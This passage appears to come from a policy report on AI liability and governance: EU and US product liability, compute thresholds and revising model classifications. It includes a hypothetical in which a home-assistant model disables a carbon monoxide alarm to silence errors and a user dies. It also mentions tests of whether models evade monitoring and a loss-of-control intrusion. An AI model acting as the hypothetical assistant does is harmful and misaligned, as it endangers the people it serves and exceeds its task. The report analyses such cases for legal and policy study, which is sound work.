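The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. A company usually holds most of the evidence about its model, so Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The company may have to compile new documents from its records. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

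The European Union also lowered the burden of proof for technically complex cases. If proving the defect or its link to the damage would be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works.

Germany went further than the directive by letting courts order third parties to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman gives suppliers and market surveillance authorities as examples, and an outside laboratory that had tested the model seems to qualify too. Third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer. For a litigant's own secrets, such as source code or training data, a court can appoint an expert to examine them before the other side sees them.

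A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A late discovery about an unchanged model does not restart the ten years.

A substantial modification restarts the time limits because the European Union treats the result as a new product. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. That is too broad if it includes routine updates, which do not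 affect the time limits under recital 58.

If a provider trains its 2026 model further in 2028 and unexpectedly gives it much stronger hacking skills, the Commission still regards it as the same model under the AI Act, but a court hearing an injury claim could regard it as a new product from 2028.

### Design and warnings in US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 2, a product must have been defective when it was sold or distributed. Its design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. A design claim is therefore weak if it rests on a danger that nobody could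 have foreseen at the time of sale or distribution.

Section 10 covers what a seller learns later. A seller may be liable for failing to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which requires four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
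3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

This duty can apply even if the product was not defective when the company sold it. It normally requires only a warning. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the law requires a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily and handles it carelessly.

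States differ on how much of the Restatement they follow, since it is not a statute. Some recognise a narrower duty to warn after sale, or none. California, where many of the chatbot cases are, also lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the EU's test.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Before applying any of these rules, a US court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

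The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought over the suicide of her son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. Both are partly right, because the judge accepted the classification but did so at an early stage, when courts assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, so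 *Garcia* never went to trial.

AI companies still dispute that their chatbots are products under product liability law. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. In those proceedings OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", which would put it outside product liability (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, again arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). Google made a similar argument in May about its chatbot's outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

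A court can let a case continue without addressing which date counts. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to proceed, but the dispute was about whether the suit duplicated one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The companies' best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia that described a poisonous mushroom as edible, and the Ninth Circuit held that a book's ideas are not a product, even if its paper and binding are. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the same reasoning protects most chatbot answers and that liability would lead companies to block useful information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable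 result under the old directive in a case about a newspaper that printed a harmful health tip.

Plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by suing over design. That approach worked in June 2026, when a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge distinguished harm caused by the platforms' features from harm caused by their content. Meta plans to appeal.

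A chatbot's design determines what it writes, so the two can be hard to separate. If a model explains how to attack a computer network, a claim against its developer looks much like the mushroom case. But the developer can hardly compare the model to a book if it carries out the attack itself. Product liability may therefore suit AI agents better than chatbots, although most of the early cases are about conversations.

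The UK has also not settled whether software and AI systems count as products. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that they should, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), but the government will not decide before the final report, due in late 2027.

### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company launches a home assistant on 1 February 2027. Its model runs on the company's servers and can operate household devices. On the same day, the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download for free and offers paid technical support for them.

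On 1 February 2028, outside researchers report that after running for several days, the model sometimes turns off a carbon monoxide alarm to stop repeated error messages. The company does nothing. On 1 June 2028, carbon monoxide poisons a customer of the hosted assistant after the model turns off the customer's alarm. The same thing happens to a man who downloaded the weights in March 2027 and runs them at home.

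| What the court has to decide | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU: up to what date does new knowledge count against the company? | Probably 1 June 2028 | 1 February 2027 if control ended at release, otherwise 1 June 2028 |
| EU: is the missing update the company's problem? | Yes, because it could have changed the model itself | Only if it still had control |
| US: when must the design have been defective? | When the company supplied the assistant, which may mean the start of the subscription or each later use | March 2027, when the man got his copy |
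| US: did the company have to warn people after February 2028? | Probably, because it has customer accounts and can message users | Less clearly, because it may not know who has the weights |

The hosted customer has a strong claim in the EU. People can expect a home assistant to leave a safety alarm on, and the company had four months to fix a published problem. The company might have lost even if the poisoning had happened in June 2027, before the researchers' discovery, because finding the fault did not take a scientific advance. Its own testers could have found it by leaving the model running for several days. The company would have a better defence if the researchers had needed to invent a new method.

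The man with the downloaded weights would first have to show that the free release was part of a commercial activity, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside one. The paid support should help him. He would then have to win the argument about control, or show that the company could have discovered the fault by the time of release. If the company had published corrected weights in March 2028 and he had ignored them, recital 51 would help the company. A court could also reduce his compensation if he was negligent.

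If he had instead bought an assistant that another firm had built on the downloaded weights, he could sue that firm. As the assistant's manufacturer, it would be liable for a defective component it had put there, even if it showed that the fault came from someone else's model.

In the United States, the hosted customer's easiest argument may be that the company should have warned her. All four conditions appear to hold, since the company could have read the report and sent every user a message that afternoon. She could also argue that the company supplied the assistant again each time she used it, which would make the design on 1 June 2028 the relevant one. Courts have not settled how the idea of a sale applies to a service that changes from day to day. For the downloaded weights, the company could at least have put a notice on the download page, but many people who already had a copy would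 never have seen it. Someone who downloaded the weights after February 2028 would have a simpler case, because the company supplied that copy after the danger became public.

### What a classification or an old test would prove

A court would learn very little about the alarm from whether the model was in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, because a much weaker model outside the class could make the same mistake. The Commission also states in its classification guidelines that they do not govern liability law.

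A breach of the provider's duties could matter more. In the European Union, Article 10(2)(b) requires courts to presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant could try to rely on this presumption by alleging a breach of the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The argument would be difficult in this example, because that duty concerns large-scale harm and the claimant's injury happened in one house. It would be more convincing after an attack that hurt thousands of people.

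An evaluation from February 2027 would help show how the company tested the model and what it knew. In the EU, careful testing is not in itself a defence, because liability does not require fault. The record could support the state-of-knowledge defence if it showed that the company had used the best methods available. It could also damage that defence by revealing a test that was left out, for example if testers had recorded that they stopped every run after two hours. In a US negligence claim, the same record would help a jury decide whether the company had acted reasonably.

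Under Article 7(3), a later update does not on its own make the earlier version defective, so fixing the model in February 2028 would not have been an admission of a defect. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove a defect, although California's courts can allow it in strict liability cases.

The company also has a reason to keep the original weights and test logs after it retires the model. Someone may sue almost ten years after release, or later if the harm is an illness that develops slowly. The company may then need to rerun its old tests to show what anyone could have found in 2027.

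## Is it better to fix a classification or keep it open to revision?

Lawmakers can let a classification change and still give companies certainty by fixing in advance who may change it, on what evidence and with how much notice. A compute threshold that is never updated is a poor alternative, because training methods improve so fast that within two years the same amount of compute produces a much more capable model. Revision helps least after people have downloaded a model's weights, so the decision before release matters most for models with downloadable weights.

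### What happens to a threshold that nobody updates

Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the amount falls about sixfold a year. If that rate holds for two years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ 6² = 10^25 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8×10^23 FLOP.

A model trained with that much compute is far below the EU's threshold for the systemic-risk class.

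To get the sixfold figure, the researchers first used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability is to stay the same while b rises by 0.297, the logarithm of compute has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing compute by roughly six.

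The estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family on its own gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older figure of threefold. The choice makes an enormous difference after only two years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years |
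|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^25 |
| 3× | *International AI Safety Report* | 1.1×10^24 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8×10^23 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues' estimate for the most efficient models | 1.2×10^23 |
| 50× | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 4×10^21 |

The calculation also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, that the gains are the same for small and large training runs, and that every developer can use the latest methods. The last assumption is doubtful because companies keep many of their methods secret. A small laboratory may need far more than 2.8×10^23 FLOP to do what a leading one can.

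Even if the calculation is right, it does not show that the EU threshold misses today's leading models. A model that needs 2.8×10^23 FLOP in 2026 to match the leading models of 2024 is two years behind, so it would probably not count as having high-impact capabilities. A company that still uses 10^25 FLOP gets a model that would have needed 3.6×10^26 FLOP with 2024 methods.

Whether the threshold should go down or up depends on its purpose. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when newer models can do it better, so a law aimed at that ability needs a lower threshold as methods improve. A law aimed only at the newest and least understood models might need a higher one as more companies can afford large training runs. The EU's Act contains this tension. Article 51(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, gives "algorithmic improvements or increased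 hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons to update the thresholds, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, while cheaper hardware is, if anything, a reason to raise them.

### Many leading models may be below the states' threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His statement gave the states a more immediate reason to look at their definitions. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that the models trained below that level included some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

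If Anthropic counted compute as the states do, most of its 2026 models are below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so they are not frontier models there. California then does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for them, however capable they are, and the incident-reporting duty does not cover them either. California also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models and about how the company manages such risk. The first part of that ban might not cover a false claim about a model below the threshold.

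Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because "most" suggests that it trained at least one model above the threshold, and one is enough. It also publishes system cards for its models whether or not a state requires them. The gap would matter more with a company that published only what the law required.

McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家. That is at best part of the explanation, because a lower threshold would not have made the attack a critical safety incident in California. A loss of control counts as one there only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack was a computer intrusion.

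Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Companies rarely ask for rules they expect to hurt them more than most competitors, so the advice is more credible. But AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, discussing the industry's recent calls for regulation, points out that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

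### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the EU figure of 10^25 by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Recital 111, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time". But the Commission has to act only "when necessary", and the Act sets no date for it to decide whether a change is necessary.

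California's legislators kept the power to revise the definitions themselves. The state's Department of Technology must send them recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training, that are simple to use and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because companies usually keep the figures secret, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests how wrong outside estimates can be.

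As of early December 2026, neither threshold has changed. If California's department recommends 10^25 in January, companies will probably have a long time to prepare. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 by default. Legislators could bring it into force at once with a two-thirds vote, or sooner than usual through a special session. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would take only 1.7×10^24 when the new definition took effect in January 2028.

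California's government has proposed moving towards continuous oversight, but the proposals won't be binding until the legislature acts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed evaluators would keep assessing large developers and give regulators their unredacted findings, and officials could order an immediate halt to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Wiblin adds that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.

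### Certainty and cost

The main argument for a fixed classification is that companies need to know their duties before they spend tens of millions on a training run. The European Commission gave legal certainty as its reason for treating later versions as the same model. The argument has also come up over the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law. thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that an early critic accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI but objected that the regulator could move the thresholds.

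Critics can reasonably object that revision makes the rules unpredictable if officials can change a threshold overnight and apply it to models already on sale. Lawmakers can limit that power by requiring officials to present evidence, give notice and let developers respond. If a threshold changes every January after six months' notice, developers can predict it nearly as well as a fixed one.

A fixed threshold also gives less certainty than it seems to, because governments that cannot revise a classification may use another law instead, as the US government did with its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would probably have preferred a review procedure with known criteria. In practice, the choice may be between orderly revision and the ad hoc revision that Christopher Padilla criticised.

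In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected on grounds of cost to a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

His prediction is plausible if the threshold stays fixed, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve. But this is a stronger argument for raising the threshold later than for rejecting 10^25 now. Lawmakers can also protect start-ups with a revenue test, as California does. The FRONTIER Act similarly applies its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

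### Would companies stop looking for dangers?

A serious problem with revision is that a company has a reason not to run a test if a bad result can bring new duties. Economists have studied this problem with other products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Testing can only help a firm that may keep bad results to itself. If the firm must publish them, testing may drive away customers, so it may choose to know less.

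The effect disappeared in their model when firms were strictly liable, because they then paid for the harm their products caused regardless of what they had known, and ignorance saved them no money. AI companies are only partly subject to strict liability, since many of the harms that frontier laws address are outside the EU's product liability rules and US courts often consider what a company could have foreseen.

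A provider whose model falls below the EU's compute threshold has an incentive not to test it. The Commission may designate the model if the provider publishes tests showing that it matches the best models, but the model may stay outside the class if the provider never runs them. This incentive is weaker for a model already in the class through its compute, because no result can make its legal status worse. A bad result can still oblige a signatory of the EU Code to update its Model Report and add safeguards.

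Fixing the classification at release would not solve this, because it would move the incentive to the months before release, when a company has the most money at stake and the fewest outsiders can check its work. It would be better to take the decision to test away from the company. The EU Code does this in part by scheduling assessments and giving independent evaluators access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and giving evaluators the same access as employees.

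Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that outside auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's experts therefore suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors.

### Who would do the reviewing?

Keeping classifications open to revision requires staff to review them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, when the EU's enforcement powers were about to begin. Suppose the unit had to review 50 models twice a year, and each review took three people two weeks. The reviews would take 600 person-weeks a year. If each of the 36 people worked 44 weeks a year, that would be about 38% of the unit's 1,584 person-weeks,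 before anyone investigated an incident or read a new Model Report.

A fixed compute threshold needs far fewer people to apply, since an official only has to check a number. This is the best practical argument for it, and is why even critics of compute thresholds tend to keep them as a first step. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's working group, recommended compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in the news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. How much scrutiny a model received would then depend on initial risk evaluations and evidence of its effects.

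A small office could also reassess a model only after a serious incident, a large jump in users or a test result that contradicted the provider's own assessment. Private evaluators could do more of the technical work, but Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified ones to audit every laboratory in depth.

The Carnegie report on California's law, by Ziosi and others, describes the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Incident reports and outside tests help with both problems, but only if officials have a procedure for acting on what they learn about a model.

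### Weights that nobody can recall

A later decision can lead a company to add a filter to a model it hosts, limit access to it or switch it off. The decision does not affect copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The emergency halt that California's government proposes would have the same limit.

The argument for getting the classification right before release is much stronger for downloadable models. thezvi argues that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if it also lets anyone publish any open model, whatever officials decide.

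In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It proposed that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This approach works if officials can foresee the dangers of each generation of models from the one before. They could see that one open model helped attackers a little and stop the release of a more dangerous successor. The approach fails if a new harness makes an already released model dangerous, because attackers can run the old weights with the new software on their own computers.

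Reclassifying a model still has some uses after people have downloaded it. Hosting sites can remove it, which keeps it from less determined users, and companies that build products on it learn that they need stronger safeguards. Reclassification could also bring duties for the provider's next version, which under the Commission's guidelines may legally be the same model. But these gains are modest compared with switching off a hosted model, which justifies a wider safety margin before anyone publishes the weights.

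### Thresholds that move with the field

A threshold could be designed to update automatically. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) called fixed compute thresholds short-sighted and favoured ones that change as the field advances. One option is to cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

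Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover:

| Definition | Models covered |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

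The first two rows give 90% ranges, and the third gives the range of median forecasts for each year. A unit of 36 people could plausibly examine 15 new models a year, but the fixed thresholds would cover more new models every year. The forecasts date from April 2025 and depend on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are as inflated for other companies' models as Anthropic says they are for Claude, all three rows may be too high.

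A relative threshold has two defects, even if the number of models above it stays stable. Suppose the largest run so far used 8×10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 8×10^25. If another company then finishes a run of 8×10^27, the threshold rises to 8×10^26, and a model trained with 2×10^26 falls below it although its capabilities have not changed. The model's provider may not know this has happened, because the other company has no reason to publish its figure. Setting an official threshold each year would at least solve the second problem.

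The largest training run also may not produce the most capable model. OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws largely assumed capability came from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. One very large, inefficient run could therefore push better models out of a category defined relative to the largest run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP or more, most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below the category's threshold.

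In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lower loss means a better model, however much compute it took, so the measure takes account of better algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi considers the measure useful but notes that scores are hard to compare across companies because they use different text data and split text into tokens differently.

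Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures, which use Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
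| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the stronger model. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests on finished models with other checks, such as tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and with outside auditors working inside the company. This suggests basing legal classification on benchmarks, which the Commission can already add by delegated act. But benchmark scores depend on the setup, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did, so a threshold would have to specify a setup, and officials would have to revise the threshold as better setups appeared.

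### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed avoiding the problem by regulating companies rather than models. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. The developer's duties would extend to its whole operation, including unreleased models. A late discovery about a model would not affect whether the law applied, because the company would already be covered.

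A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a similar idea. Its measures of a company's size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP. A new state commission could adjust the compute threshold. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which analyses initiatives for the state, describes the commission as an independent body with authority to regulate "frontier AI companies".

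This approach suits expensive, centralised development. A company's spending is also easier to audit than a model's abilities, and a start-up can tell that it is far below the threshold. The approach works badly if a small firm distils a dangerous model from a larger one or removes the safeguards from downloaded weights. Such a firm may have 20 employees and hardly any revenue, so a law that used only company-level criteria would miss it.

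Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea is therefore more convincing as an addition to a model test than as a replacement. California combines the two but requires both tests to be met, which is why so many Claude models fall outside its rules. The legislature could instead make large developers responsible for any model above a much lower threshold and keep a separate rule for dangerous models from small firms. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers would be a step in this direction.

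### When a large platform stops being large

The EU already has a classification that its regulator must end under set conditions. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, the Commission designates a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months. Designation brings extra duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, which begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If the number of users later stays below 45 million for a full year, the Commission must end the designation.

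The Commission used this exit in May 2025, when it announced it was removing the pornography site Stripchat from the list because the site's user numbers had stayed below the threshold. The extra duties were to end four months later, while the general rules for online platforms continued to apply.

The AI Act could use the same structure. A model that entered the systemic-risk class because of its compute might leave after being well behind the most advanced models for a year. The waiting period would stop a model from moving in and out of the class with each benchmark result, and its provider would no longer depend on the Commission's goodwill.

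The comparison fails because a platform that loses users reaches fewer people, which weakens the reason for its extra duties, while an AI model that falls behind its rivals is as capable as before. The model may even become more dangerous as people build better tools for it. An exit rule for models would therefore need a second condition, such as recent tests showing no serious risk with the best available elicitation. Otherwise the Commission would release models from their duties merely because even more dangerous ones had appeared.

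Counting users is also harder than it sounds. The online retailer Zalando reported 83 million users but argued that only about 31 million should count, based on outside sellers' share of sales on its site. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own products. Companies will certainly also go to court over whether a model is "well behind" the best, since that is harder to define than a number of users.

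### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Medical-device regulators in the United States faced a similar problem with software that keeps improving. A significant change to an approved device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a company could have to file one each time it retrained its software. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their risks and benefits.

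For example, the manufacturer of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy for each brand. Under the plan, the company can release the retrained version without another application only if it passes. A change that gives the software a new purpose, such as finding tumours, needs a new application.

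The FDA's advance approval of manufacturers' update plans is the best evidence that a regulator can allow change without giving up legal certainty. The manufacturer knows on the first day which updates it may make, and the FDA reviews one plan instead of a separate application for each update. California similarly lets each large developer set its own rule for when a modified model needs a new transparency report, but no official approves that rule.

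General-purpose models are a poor fit for such plans in one respect. A stroke detector has one job and a right answer for each scan, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do after further training. A plan could therefore limit only known dangers, for example by capping scores on hacking or biology tests. The plans also cover only changes that a manufacturer intends to make, so they don't help if someone discovers a dangerous ability in software that nobody has changed.

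The FDA generally requires medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction within 30 days of learning about it if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if nobody has been hurt yet. An equivalent rule for frontier models would require developers to report a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard when they found one. Officials could then decide whether to reopen the model's classification before anyone used the capability to cause harm.
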